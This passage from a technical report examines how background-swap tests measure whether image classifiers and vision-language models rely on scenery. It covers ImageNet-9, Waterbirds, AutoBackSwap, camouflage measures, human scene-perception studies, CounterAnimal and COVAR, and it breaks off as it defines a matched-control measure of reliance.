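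They made seven edited versions of each image:

| Version | Subject | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Original |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with repeated background | Original |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Original |
| Only-FG | Original | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Original | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Original | From an image of a random class |
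| Mixed-Next | Original | From the next class in the list |

Models trained only on images without the subject still classified 42% to 49% of the original photographs correctly, against 11% for random guessing, so the backgrounds contain a lot of information about the class. The edit itself can also leave information about the class in the image. The model trained on No-FG images, in which a black silhouette replaces the subject, scored 71% on test images of the same kind, probably because the silhouette still shows the subject's shape.

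The size of a removed rectangle is also a clue, and it apparently helped the model trained on subjects against black score about 23%. A model trained on random backgrounds scored about 15% on the same kind of images, closer to chance.

The background gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for models trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for models trained on just the nine classes. For ResNet-50, it was 6.0 points with full ImageNet training and 14.3 with nine-class training. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain this difference but left the question open. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and using more images of the same classes had no noticeable effect.

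The model misclassified 87.5% of subjects on at least one background, but some backgrounds caused far more errors than others. The most misleading insect background led the model to classify 52% of non-insect subjects as insects, but most insect backgrounds had this effect much less often.

Xiao and colleagues also report that the model needed the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. These are images it classified correctly in the original photograph but not when the subject was pasted onto a random background. Because the comparison is with an untouched photograph, the figure includes errors caused by the pasting itself. The same model scored 86% on the originals, 74% on composites with a background from the same class, and 54% on composites with a random background. More than a third of the total drop occurred with the kind of background unchanged, so the true share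 of images that depend on the background is probably well below 35%.

All these figures are for models from 2020 or earlier. Among them, the more accurate models did better even on images with only a background, but accuracy rose faster on composites with misleading backgrounds, and the gap tended to shrink. That trend can't safely be extended to current models without testing them. The 2026 study by Bersch and colleagues, described earlier, still found substantial losses with a different set of cut-outs.

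### Training on swapped backgrounds

The ImageNet-9 composites can also serve as training images. This is a possible remedy for background shortcuts, and it provides a check on the test. If researchers control the link between subject and background during training, they know roughly what the background gap should be. Xiao and colleagues trained the same kind of network on each version of the images:

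| Training images | Accuracy on same-class backgrounds | Accuracy on random backgrounds | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-Same | 74.4% | 51.4% | 23.0 |
| Original photographs | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 |
| Mixed-Rand | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 |
| Mixed-Next | 48.5% | 53.3% | −4.8 |

The gap is large when the training backgrounds match the class and practically zero when they are random. The near-zero gap is the correct result, because a network trained on random backgrounds has no background shortcut to learn. It also shows that pasting artefacts alone do not create a gap, since this network was tested on the same composites as the others.

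The last row shows a network trained on Mixed-Next. Dogs appear in bird scenery in that set, so the network can learn that bird scenery means "dog". Dog scenery then misleads it when the image shows a dog, and the gap turns negative. The network scored 78% on test images with the same shifted backgrounds as in training. The test therefore detects a false rule that the researchers planted and that ordinary photographs would not teach.

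Training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 86% to 73%. Most of this loss seems to come from training on composites instead of real photographs, because the network trained on Mixed-Same scored only 75% on the originals even though it could still use the background. Breaking the link with the background seems to account for less than two points. Better cut-outs, or a mixture of composites and photographs, might avoid much of the loss.

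Zhou and colleagues tried such a mixture for action recognition. They placed the people from their training clips on unrelated scenes and added the results to the originals, doubling the training set to 49,336 clips. On mismatched clips, the Slow-Only classifier's answers then matched the background 14% of the time, down from 23%, and were correct 15% of the time, up from 10%. Its accuracy on ordinary clips fell from 50% to 47%.

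Another of their designs combined the full video with a cut-out of the person. With the extra composites, its accuracy rose from 13% to 24% on mismatched clips but fell from 52% to 40% on ordinary clips. Part of the drop comes from no longer using a clue that is usually right. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often people in the intended setting do things in unusual places.

### Waterbirds and AutoBackSwap

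The Waterbirds dataset (2020) consists of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. All but 240 of its training images show a bird in its usual surroundings. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which here is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

In June 2026, Roder and Schweighofer used Waterbirds to test AutoBackSwap, a method that trains a classifier on images with automatically swapped backgrounds. A person divided each of 287 images into a 16 × 16 grid and marked the squares containing part of the bird, which took a little over four hours. A small network trained on these examples then marked the remaining training images, and a second network filled the holes left by removing the birds. During the classifier's training, the software pasted each bird onto randomly chosen backgrounds at varying sizes, positions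 and angles.

The researchers trained each method twice, with and without the 240 exceptions. For comparison, they included Group DRO, which gives extra weight to the group with the highest error, and DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on a set with equal numbers from each group. They also included a 2021 method by Chang and colleagues that alters images using accurate outlines of every bird. These are the worst-group accuracies for ResNet-50, averaged over five runs:

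| Training method | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Ordinary training on images in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water serves as a positive control, a case in which the tester knows that a shortcut is available and checks that the test finds it. The network could reach perfect training accuracy using only the background. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

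This low score can't be due to bad cut-outs or birds that are hard to recognise, because AutoBackSwap reached 92.2% on the same test images. It started from the same training photographs, again with no exceptions to the link between bird and background, so those photographs contained enough information to recognise the birds. AutoBackSwap mainly changed that link, although it also varied the birds' size, position and angle.

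Group DRO and DFR work by giving more weight to exceptions, so they fail when there are none. Swapping backgrounds creates new exceptions. The pattern was similar with a vision transformer. Ordinary training scored 63.1% with exceptions and 21.4% without, while AutoBackSwap scored 90.8% and 89.8%.

The Waterbirds test images are composites, so a classifier trained on more composites might benefit from having seen many pasted birds. Roder and Schweighofer also used two sets of pictures that an image generator had drawn whole, where familiarity with pasted edges can't explain the gains. On Spurious Vehicles, which has four types of vehicle in settings such as cities and rough tracks, AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%. On Spawrious, which has four dog breeds in six kinds of scenery, the effect depended on how the researchers had divided the images. Accuracy rose from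 50.7% to 78.0% in one arrangement but stayed at about 89% in the easiest.

AutoBackSwap was not very sensitive to how it filled the holes. Filling them with the average colour of the image reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by only about two points. The masks mattered more, because accuracy fell sharply when they missed parts of the bird. Including some of the old background did little harm.

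### Background or unfamiliar class names?

Roder and Schweighofer also tested three general-purpose models on Waterbirds zero-shot, meaning the models had not been trained on it. The table includes their results on Spawrious, where the ranges cover six arrangements of dogs and scenery.

| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, overall | Spawrious, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 31.5% | 60.0% | 79.6–92.4% |
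| SAM 3 | 38.0% | 64.1% | 51.2–64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.6% | 86.5% | 72.8–85.7% |

The 31.5% that CLIP scored on Waterbirds is close to the 33.4% of the classifier trained without exceptions, but CLIP's low score may be due at least partly to the class names rather than the background. The classifier had learned the two classes from labelled examples, whereas CLIP had only their names. "Landbird" is a rare word, and few people caption a photograph of a duck with "waterbird".

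A model that can't match the names "landbird" and "waterbird" to the right birds can get a very low worst-group score without using the background. Suppose it labels 90% of the birds in every group as landbirds. It will then be right about 90% of landbirds and 10% of waterbirds on either background. A model that picks the label matching the background 90% of the time will be right about 90% of the birds in their usual surroundings and 10% of the others. Both models have a worst-group accuracy of 10%.

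The class names may also interact with the background. CLIP chooses the label whose text best matches the whole image, and "waterbird" contains the word "water", so a lake behind a sparrow could improve the match with "waterbird" even if CLIP recognizes the sparrow. SAM 3 is mainly a segmentation model, so Roder and Schweighofer gave it both class names and took the one for which it marked the larger area. This is an indirect way to classify a bird, and an odd class name could easily change the result.

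CLIP does much better on dog breeds, which fits the idea that names are part of the problem, since "corgi" and "labrador" are common words that don't describe scenery. The dog pictures also differ in other ways, so the results don't prove it. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that dogs are very common in the training data of such models and that breeds aren't strongly linked to particular backgrounds in ordinary photographs.

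The Qwen3-VL result is better evidence that the background matters. The model scored 70.6% when told to ignore the background, and significantly lower without that instruction. The class names were the same both times, so unfamiliar names can't explain the difference. The 70.6% score therefore shouldn't be used to represent how the model performs without the instruction.

A tester could separate the two explanations by giving the models species names to choose from, such as "mallard" and "cardinal", and sorting the answers into landbirds and waterbirds afterwards. It would also help to show every bird on both land and water backgrounds. If CLIP still chose waterbird species more often when the birds were over water, the background would be influencing its answers, regardless of how it interprets the word "waterbird".

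## When the subject resembles the new background or carries the old one

A background swap can mislead even with a perfect matte. A white bird pasted onto snow is hard to see, so a model may miss it for that reason alone, and the test then usually overstates how much the model relies on backgrounds. A surfer pasted into an office still wears a wetsuit, so a model may recognise him by a clue it associates with the sea, and the test then understates that reliance.

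### A white bird on snow

Suppose the bird has a brightness of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightness changes by 0.7 across the bird's outline against a dark forest at 0.2, but by only 0.05 against snow at 0.95. The cut-out is identical in both composites, but its shape is almost invisible against the snow.

The direction of the bias depends on which background hides the animal. If the bird normally lives in forests, snow is the misleading background, and the extra errors there widen the background gap. For a polar bear, snow is the usual scene, so poor visibility lowers the score on same-class backgrounds and narrows the gap.

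The simplest measure of visibility is the difference in colour between a thin band just inside the subject's outline and another just outside it. This measure ignores texture, so a smooth grey egg on black-and-white gravel might score zero even though its smoothness makes it easy to spot.

*The Making and Breaking of Camouflage* (Lamdouar, Xie and Zisserman, 2023) proposes two better measures that need only the image and the subject's mask. The first rebuilds the animal from the most similar 7 × 7-pixel patches of nearby background and counts the pixels that closely match the original. An animal that differed in colour from its surroundings scored 0.11, and a well-matched one scored 0.82. The second compares the animal's true outline with the edges detected in the photograph, and approaches 1 as the outline disappears. The two can disagree, because an Arctic fox may match the colours of the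 landscape and still have a visible outline.

A broken outline seems to matter more than a close match in brightness for hiding an object from people. In *Quantifying camouflage*, Troscianko, Skelhorn and Stevens (2017) asked people to find artificial prey on photographs of tree bark. They measured how disrupted each prey's outline was by comparing false edges that cut across it with edges that run along it. The tenth of prey with the most disrupted outlines took 4.4 seconds to find on average, against 2.0 seconds for the least disrupted tenth. The measure explained only about 8% of the variation in search times, but differences in brightness explained less than a tenth as much. However, the researchers had generated the prey from the bark images, which limited those differences, so brightness may matter more for subjects pasted from unrelated photographs.

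A subject's visibility depends on both the subject and the background, so a tester has to score each composite. *An overview of GabRat edge disruption and its new extensions* gives the example of a blue object with black markings, whose outline is clear on white but breaks up on green because the blue contrasts less with the background than with the markings. The subject's position also matters. *Background matching and disruptive coloration as habitat-specific strategies for camouflage* describes a study in which researchers placed each crab in 50 positions on each of 94 backgrounds, giving 4,700 measurements per crab.

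How well a subject blends into its background also depends on scale. *Look Where Camouflage Breaks* measures concealment at nine levels of smoothing, because fine patterns can match the surroundings while the body as a whole remains lighter or darker than them. Many models shrink an image before processing it, so testers should measure visibility at the size the model receives.

*SeamCam* measures how hard an animal is to locate rather than how closely it matches its surroundings. A detector takes the animal's name and proposes possible locations, a segmenter turns them into masks, and the score depends on how well the best combination of masks covers the real animal. The results matched people's judgements of difficulty in 78.8% of 2,390 comparisons. The method also gave a low camouflage score to a plainly visible polar bear that an older similarity measure had rated as well hidden. But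 the detector may also rely on backgrounds. If it misses a camel because the camel is not in a desert, the tester will wrongly conclude that the camel is hard to see.

### Checking with people

People can check the edited clips without relying on another model. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* had three online workers judge whether each sampled action clip with a new background showed the labelled action. The majority said yes for 85% to 96% of clips, depending on the dataset. Two ordinary classifiers scored more than 20 points lower on these clips than on the originals. The workers' task was easier, since they only had to confirm an action, while the classifiers had to choose from as many as 400.

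Low human accuracy is a good reason to set a composite aside, but high human accuracy doesn't prove that a model could make out the subject. *ChromouVQA* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) hid numbers, words and animal shapes in patterns of coloured dots and other small shapes, like those in tests for colour blindness. People recognised 89.7% of them and GPT-4o 19.0%, although it scored 77.4% on plain silhouettes. The patterns don't depict a scene, so a background shortcut can't explain the difference. Training on silhouettes paired with hidden versions raised a smaller model's average across nine tasks from 7% to 61%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

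### A control that hides the subject equally well

To separate poor visibility from the meaning of the scene, the tester needs a control background that hides the bird about as well as snow does but does not suggest a particular animal. Crumpled white paper might work, with its brightness and texture adjusted until the visibility scores match. This invented example adds a second neutral background on which the bird is easy to see:

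| Background | Bird's outline | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | Clear | 92% |
| Dark patterned cloth | Clear | 90% |
| White paper | Faint | 70% |
| Snow | Faint | 64% |

The drop from forest to snow is 28 points. Losing the forest accounts for 2 of these and the faint outline for 20. Only the remaining 6 suggest that snow itself misled the model.

White paper may suggest an indoor scene, so several neutral backgrounds are better than one. The tester could also shuffle small pieces of the snow photograph, but this adds edges that the original lacked. The 6 points also apply only to birds that are hard to see. A model may depend on the scene more when the subject is faint, so the tester should repeat the comparison with a bird that stands out against snow, such as a crow.

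### Clues that travel with the subject

Photographs of surfers usually contain both the sea and a wetsuit, so a model can learn to rely on either. Replacing the sea leaves the wetsuit in the image. If the model answers correctly because of the wetsuit, the test will miss any reliance on the sea.

The subject's lighting, pose and size can also carry over from the old background. A surfer moved into an office may still have blue-green light on his skin and a crouch that makes sense only on a wave. *Scene Perception* (Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz, 1982) lists five relations between an object and its setting: the object blocks the view of what is behind it, rests on a surface, appears in likely scenes, occupies likely positions in them, and has a familiar size. A background swap should change only how likely the object is in the scene. If the surfer hovers over the carpet or is only as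 tall as a filing cabinet, the swap breaks other relations as well.

Frozen clips show roughly how much models can learn from a subject's appearance. In *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, the two ordinary classifiers still identified the action in 17% to 20% of frozen clips with new backgrounds on two datasets, where random guessing would score 2% or less, and in 4% to 6% on a third dataset. Not all of these correct answers rely on shortcuts, because a single pose can be enough to identify a handstand.

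Training a model to ignore backgrounds can increase its reliance on carried clues, which a test using only moving clips would not detect. A method called FAME, which puts the moving parts of training clips on new backgrounds, raised one classifier's accuracy on moving clips with new backgrounds from 44% to 51%. Its accuracy on the frozen versions also rose, from 20% to 27%. The share of clips it got right only when they moved rose just from 28% to 30%.

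Sometimes the cut-out includes part of the old background. Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *ALBAR*, noticed that one version of this test had used rectangular boxes as masks, so the cut-outs of skiers included a patch of snow. When they cut the people out tightly, an ordinary classifier scored 18.8%, compared with 42.3% for the same type of classifier on the boxed clips in the earlier paper. The two classifiers were trained separately, but they scored within a point of each other on ordinary clips, so a difference in training is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If the tighter masks also removed skis and other equipment, that could explain part of it.

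Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, avoided most carried clues by having actors mime actions, such as shooting a basketball, without the ball or sports clothes. They transferred the actors' movements to animated characters and rendered these with transparent backgrounds, which gives an exact matte. The table shows multiple-choice scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, and for people. With four options, random guessing would score 25%.

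| Background | Gemini, casual clothes | Gemini, spacesuit | People, casual clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 52.3% | 44.2% | 99.6% |
| Fits the action | 68.6% | 75.6% | 98.5% |
| Does not fit | 37.2% | 36.1% | 99.2% |

For the character in casual clothes, replacing a background that suited the action with one that didn't lowered Gemini's score by 31 points. People's scores hardly changed, so the characters were visible enough for people to recognise the action. Each version had only 86 clips, which makes differences of a few points unreliable, but a 31-point drop is much larger than that. On live footage with the usual objects, clothes and scenery, the models had almost perfect scores. If a swap test had used cut-outs of real basketball players, it would have kept the ball and the kit, and the gap might have been much smaller.

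Testers who can't stage a mime can still record which clues are present. *Mimetics* (2019), a set of more than 700 mimed clips, has separate labels for whether an object or the scene reveals the action. If testers labelled ordinary cut-outs similarly, they could report the background gap separately for subjects without obvious clues.

### A surfer in an office

The surfer's board, wetsuit and wet hair are all inside the cut-out, but whether they belong to the subject depends on the label. If the label is "person", a good model should recognise the person without them.

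If the label is "surfer", there is a strong case for treating the board as part of the subject, because surfing normally means riding one. But the board can also be context for recognising the person. Davenport (2007) found that people reported objects more accurately next to a related object than next to an unrelated one, whether or not the objects fitted the background. The wetsuit is less essential, since people also surf in swimming trunks and divers wear wetsuits too. Wet hair shows only that someone has been in water or rain, so it seems to belong with the scene. Moayeri and colleagues instead treated "wet" as an attribute of the object in their image collection, like wings or wheels.

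Suppose a model gives "surfer" a probability of 0.97 when the complete cut-out appears on a different stretch of sea. The tester films the same person in the same pose with different clothes and equipment, so that everything classed as background can change with the scene. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| What counts as the subject | What appears in the office | Probability of "surfer" | Fall from 0.97 |
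|---|---|---|---|
| Person, board, wetsuit and wet hair | The complete cut-out | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Person, board and wetsuit | The same with dry hair | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Person and board | Plain clothes, dry hair and the board | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Person only | Plain clothes, dry hair and no board | 0.05 | 0.92 |

The model hardly seems to rely on context under the broadest definition of the subject, but it relies on context a good deal when the subject is the person and the board. In the last row, little in the image still suggests surfing, so "surfer" is no longer a sensible answer and the result is not evidence of a fault. The person and the board are therefore the most useful subject for this label.

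The fall of 0.32 combines the effects of the scene, the clothes and the hair. To separate them, the tester also places the person on the sea with the board, but in plain clothes and with dry hair. If the model gives "surfer" a probability of 0.93 for this image, moving the same cut-out to the office lowers it by 0.28. That is four times the fall for the complete cut-out, so the wetsuit and wet hair masked most of the model's reliance on the sea.

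Blue-green light from the water is part of the old scene under any of these definitions. The tester can avoid it by filming in neutral light, or correct the colour once and use the same corrected cut-out on every background.

### When the scene is legitimate evidence

People don't ignore the background either, at least at a glance, though this report has so far treated a model that ignores it as the ideal. *Context in Object and Scene Perception* (Davenport, 2005) includes a 2004 study by Davenport and Mary Potter that resembles a background-swap test for people. They pasted objects into 28 colour photographs, then exchanged objects between pairs of scenes, so that a zebra appeared in a living room and a sofa on the African plains. Twelve people saw each picture once for 80 milliseconds, followed by a jumbled image that cut short their view, and then typed the object's name.

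Participants named 82% of objects correctly when the scene fitted the object and 68% when it didn't. Another twelve people, asked to name the scene instead, were right 70% of the time when the object fitted it and 54% when it didn't.

A third group saw the objects on plain white and named 91% of them, a higher share than people named in fitting scenes. Davenport and Potter suggest that isolated objects benefit from a clear contour, which the white bird loses on snow. People's mistakes also differed from those of many models. In 168 trials with unfitting scenes, people named the object that belonged in the scene only once.

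Researchers have disagreed about whether scenes help people see objects. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, note that later studies had difficulty replicating the early results. In some early experiments, people had to say whether a named object had appeared in a scene. They were more likely to say yes to a sofa after seeing a living room, even if there was no sofa. When Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson corrected for this bias in the late 1990s, the benefit disappeared. Davenport and Potter didn't give people names to choose from, and replied that the critics had shown the same objects and scenes repeatedly, which might have weakened the effect.

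An object that fits its scene may also share the scene's colours and shapes. *The influence of scene context on object recognition* describes an experiment that used greyscale pictures and matched fitting and unfitting objects for overall shape. People still recognised objects better in fitting scenes, so these similarities could not explain the advantage.

A difference in accuracy between fitting and unfitting scenes does not show whether fitting scenes help or unfitting scenes hurt. In *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, people named objects on scenes and on scrambled textures. Fitting scenes gave no significant advantage over the textures, but unfitting scenes made people less accurate. A model's accuracy gap between backgrounds could likewise come entirely from interference by unfitting ones, and testing it on a neutral background would help show whether it does.

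The argument for using context is stronger when the subject is unclear. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* notes that objects people can't recognise in isolation may become easy to recognise in a scene. Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in image classifiers in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*. Adding noise to an object lowered accuracy modestly in a fitting scene, which made up for some of the missing detail, but severely in an unfitting one, which added to the confusion.

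A simple probability calculation shows when relying on the background is reasonable. Suppose a pasture is 20 times as likely to contain a cow as a camel, and a camel is twice as likely as a cow to appear as a blurred brown shape. When such a shape appears in a pasture, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of a cow, so "cow" is the best answer. In a sharp photograph with a visible hump, the animal's appearance might favour a camel by 10,000 to 1, which would make the odds 500 to 1 in favour of a camel despite the pasture. The calculation assumes that the appearance of each kind of animal does not depend on the scene.

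The main reply to the argument for context is that a clear subject should outweigh its scene. Seijdel and colleagues showed 40 people pictures for 32 milliseconds each, and they too did worst when the object didn't fit the scene. The background mattered much less when no masking image followed the picture. The deepest networks, with up to 152 layers, also depended on the background less than the shallowest did, although the networks were given easier pictures than the people, with larger, centred objects.

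Vision-language models can still give too much weight to the scene. In an example from *ORIC* (2025), GPT-5 identified the mouse one would expect in an office but failed to recognise an out-of-place train.

Whether a model should use the scene depends on whether subjects will still appear in their usual scenes where people use the model. For software that sorts holiday photographs, a lake is useful evidence that a distant speck is a duck. Moayeri and colleagues found that models were often more sensitive to noise in the background than in the subject when classifying ships and birds. They also cite earlier work in which removing misleading clues lowered accuracy and affected some groups more than others. Fioresi and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their training method, which assumes that nothing in a still frame helps to recognise an action.

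A model should ignore the background when unusual combinations of subject and scene matter most. A driving system has to recognise a cow on a motorway, and a wildlife camera meant to find animals outside their normal range must not treat the habitat as strong evidence that they are absent. Many systems see both clear and unclear subjects, so a tester can repeat the swap with the subject at several sizes and levels of blur. An accuracy gap between backgrounds may reflect sensible use of context if it appears only when people also struggle to recognise the subject on a plain background, but a large gap is much harder to defend when people recognise the subject easily.

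## What a drop in accuracy does and does not show

Suppose a model names 85% of animals correctly in their usual surroundings and 65% elsewhere. A tester can conclude that it relies on backgrounds only if several other things are true:

- The two groups of images differ only in their backgrounds, or their other differences cancel out.
- The tester did not pick the images by looking at the model's mistakes.
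- The new backgrounds misled the model and did not simply hide the subject.

To predict mistakes in ordinary use, the tester must also assume that the effect carries over from the test images to ordinary photographs.

### CounterAnimal

Real photographs of animals in unusual places avoid the flaws of pasted images. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) uses such photographs in a test set called CounterAnimal. Wang, Lin and colleagues collected the images from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled each one by its background, such as snow, grass or water.

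They then ran a CLIP model on the photographs. For each kind of animal, the photographs with the background on which CLIP did best became the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it did worst became the "hard" group. They kept an animal only if the two accuracies differed by more than 5 percentage points. The finished set has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The same model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow and 71% on grass, and 88% of vultures against the sky and 42% in trees.

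The table compares some of the tested models. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are two vision transformer designs, and each appears with both CLIP's training and ordinary ImageNet training.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 that chose the photographs | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI's version | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
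| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI's version | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP models have learned background shortcuts, and that these shortcuts affect ImageNet models less. Earlier tests had suggested that CLIP models were more robust than ImageNet models, but those tests were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. Accuracy fell less for larger CLIP models and for those trained on carefully filtered data. More training data alone did not help much.

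The drop in the first row partly results from how the researchers chose the photographs. On average, there are about 160 easy and 130 hard photographs per animal. With groups of that size and an accuracy near 70%, chance alone would produce a difference of more than 5 points about a third of the time, and more often if the tester picks the best and worst of several backgrounds. But chance can't explain a drop of 30 points, or the drops for models that weren't used to select the photographs.

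However, all the models were tested on the same photographs. If the hard ones show animals in more awkward poses, every model will do worse on them. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree is often hunched and half hidden by branches. The ImageNet models lost 8 to 20 points, so much of CLIP's drop could come from photographs that are difficult for any model. With the ViT-B/16 design, CLIP models lost 4 to 11 points more than the ImageNet model did. That difference might come from background shortcuts, but it could also come from anything else that is hard for CLIP, because Wang and colleagues deliberately used a CLIP model to choose photographs that would expose its weaknesses. The set is therefore useful for finding those weaknesses but unfair for ranking CLIP against other kinds of model.

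How large a drop is also depends on the starting accuracy. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that answers in sentences, fell from 40% to 30%, losing a quarter of its correct answers. A large OpenAI CLIP model fell from 85% to 70%, losing less than a fifth. Wang and colleagues describe LLaVA's drop as smaller than CLIP's, which is true here in percentage points but not relative to starting accuracy. The comparison is rough, because LLaVA chose from 20 labels, while the CLIP scores listed beside it are identical to those for 1,000 labels.

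Wang and colleagues' controlled experiment is better evidence that CLIP's training can lead models to rely on backgrounds. They made images in which each of nine classes had its own background colour 80% of the time, then fine-tuned existing CLIP models on them. On images with other background colours, models fine-tuned with CLIP's own training method were no more robust than those fine-tuned with ordinary training.

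*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal in a similar way. It pairs animals that look alike, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, shows each on only one kind of background in training, and swaps the backgrounds in the test. According to the paper, a model that relies on the background must fail. But failure would not prove that the background caused it, because the animals may look different too. Ptarmigans, for instance, are white in winter and mostly brown in summer, so the bird on grass is a different colour from the bird on snow.

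### Looking for the cause of each mistake

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), questioned whether backgrounds explain CounterAnimal's results. They developed a method to find which part of an image led CLIP to its answer.

CLIP divides an image into small patches and describes each with a list of numbers. The method groups patches with similar numbers, so one group might cover a bird and another the water around it. It then blocks CLIP from using each group in turn and measures how much this weakens the match between the image and the label CLIP chose. These measurements form an attribution map, which shows how much each region contributed to the answer. A segmentation program outlines the foreground, and the researchers attribute a mistake to the foreground or the background by checking which one the map overlaps.

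They applied this to OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, which misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. They attributed some of these mistakes to the background: 6.23% of those on easy photographs and 7.26% of those on hard ones. About 60% of the mistakes across CounterAnimal were confusions between animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

The paper does not state clearly whether these last figures are percentages of the mistakes or of the photographs. They must be percentages of the mistakes, because CLIP misclassified far fewer than 60% of the photographs. Background mistakes therefore affected about 2.0% of easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones. This increase accounts for only 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points by which the error rate rose.

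That would seriously undermine CounterAnimal if the attributions were right, but they probably miss some background mistakes, partly because the researchers asked the segmentation program for all foreground objects. A bucket next to a chimpanzee therefore counted as foreground, although a tester interested only in the chimpanzee would count it as background.

A more basic problem is that the map explains only the label CLIP chose. Suppose CLIP sees a ptarmigan on grass, and the bird and the grass contribute these invented amounts to its match with two labels:

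| Region | "Ptarmigan" | "Prairie chicken" |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grass | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.23 |

CLIP labels a ptarmigan on grass "prairie chicken". The bird supplies 87% of the match with that label, so the method attributes the mistake to the foreground. Yet the bird alone matches "ptarmigan" better, and the grass changed the answer. This matters most for animals that look alike, because a small contribution from the background can decide between them. Mapping the difference between the two labels' scores would help show the background's effect, as would putting the same ptarmigan on another background.

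Attribution maps can also misrepresent what a model uses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting clues in training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For each clue, they trained a model that relied on it. They confirmed this by adding the clue to new images, which changed most of the model's answers to the class linked to that clue. They also trained models that ignored the clues.

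The maps usually highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but often did so when a model ignored it too. They did not reliably reveal the blurred background. In a study with 200 people, participants who did not know about the clues did not consistently reject the faulty models, whichever explanation method they were given. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown clues.

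Adebayo and colleagues studied four methods that calculate how sensitive an answer is to each pixel. Agarwal and colleagues make their maps by blocking whole regions, so the earlier results don't show that these maps are wrong. The results do support a simple check of the maps, training a CLIP model to rely on a known background clue and seeing whether the maps highlight it. Agarwal and colleagues tested their maps by replacing the highlighted pixels with noise. Accuracy fell faster than with other methods' maps, which shows that the highlighted regions matter but not that the maps can identify what determined a close decision.

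### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues also created a test set, COVAR. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used Emu2, an image editor, to give each photo 20 new backgrounds, including a beach, a desert and a living room. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored an average of 23.78 points lower on these 33,000 images than on the original photographs. Its accuracy barely fell for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others.

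The baseline is accuracy on the untouched photographs, so the drop includes any accuracy lost to damage from editing. The researchers prompted Emu2 to keep the subject intact, but they do not report checking that it did.

The attribution results suggest that most of the drop has a cause other than the background. CLIP misclassified 47.8% of the images with new backgrounds, and the method attributed 15.6% of those mistakes to the background. That amounts to about 7.5% of the images. Even if the original photographs had produced no such mistakes, the background would explain less than a third of the drop. Either the editing caused much of the drop, or the method misses many mistakes caused by the background, or both.

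COVAR's existing images could provide a better comparison. Every class appears on all 20 backgrounds, and some backgrounds suit a particular class, such as savanna for zebras and railway tracks for locomotives. Zebras on the edited savanna could serve as matched controls for zebras on the other edited backgrounds.

CLIP's wrong answers are stronger evidence of a shortcut than the average drop. For images with railway tracks, its most common answers were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". COVAR has no class for bullet trains or freight cars, so those two answers were always wrong, although a few may have been for images of electric locomotives, which do have a class. Someone would also need to check that the editor had not added trains to the tracks.

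Agarwal and colleagues then altered the edited images in other ways. The table shows some results for the same CLIP model. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the share of mistakes attributed to the background.

| Further change | Accuracy | Mistakes attributed to background | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| Mirror image | 52.3% | 13.8% | 6.6% |
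| New viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| Smaller subject | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

A new viewpoint halved accuracy, but most of the additional mistakes were not background mistakes. Shrinking the subject lowered accuracy by about the same amount and more than doubled the share of background mistakes. A background swap that also shrinks the subject can therefore lower accuracy directly and make the model rely more on the scene. Image generators produced both the new viewpoints and the wider scenes, so distortion in the images may explain some of these losses.

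### Subtracting a control

The October 2026 study by Mohammad and Younis includes a matched control in its definition of reliance:

reliance = error rate after a misleading edit − error rate after a control edit

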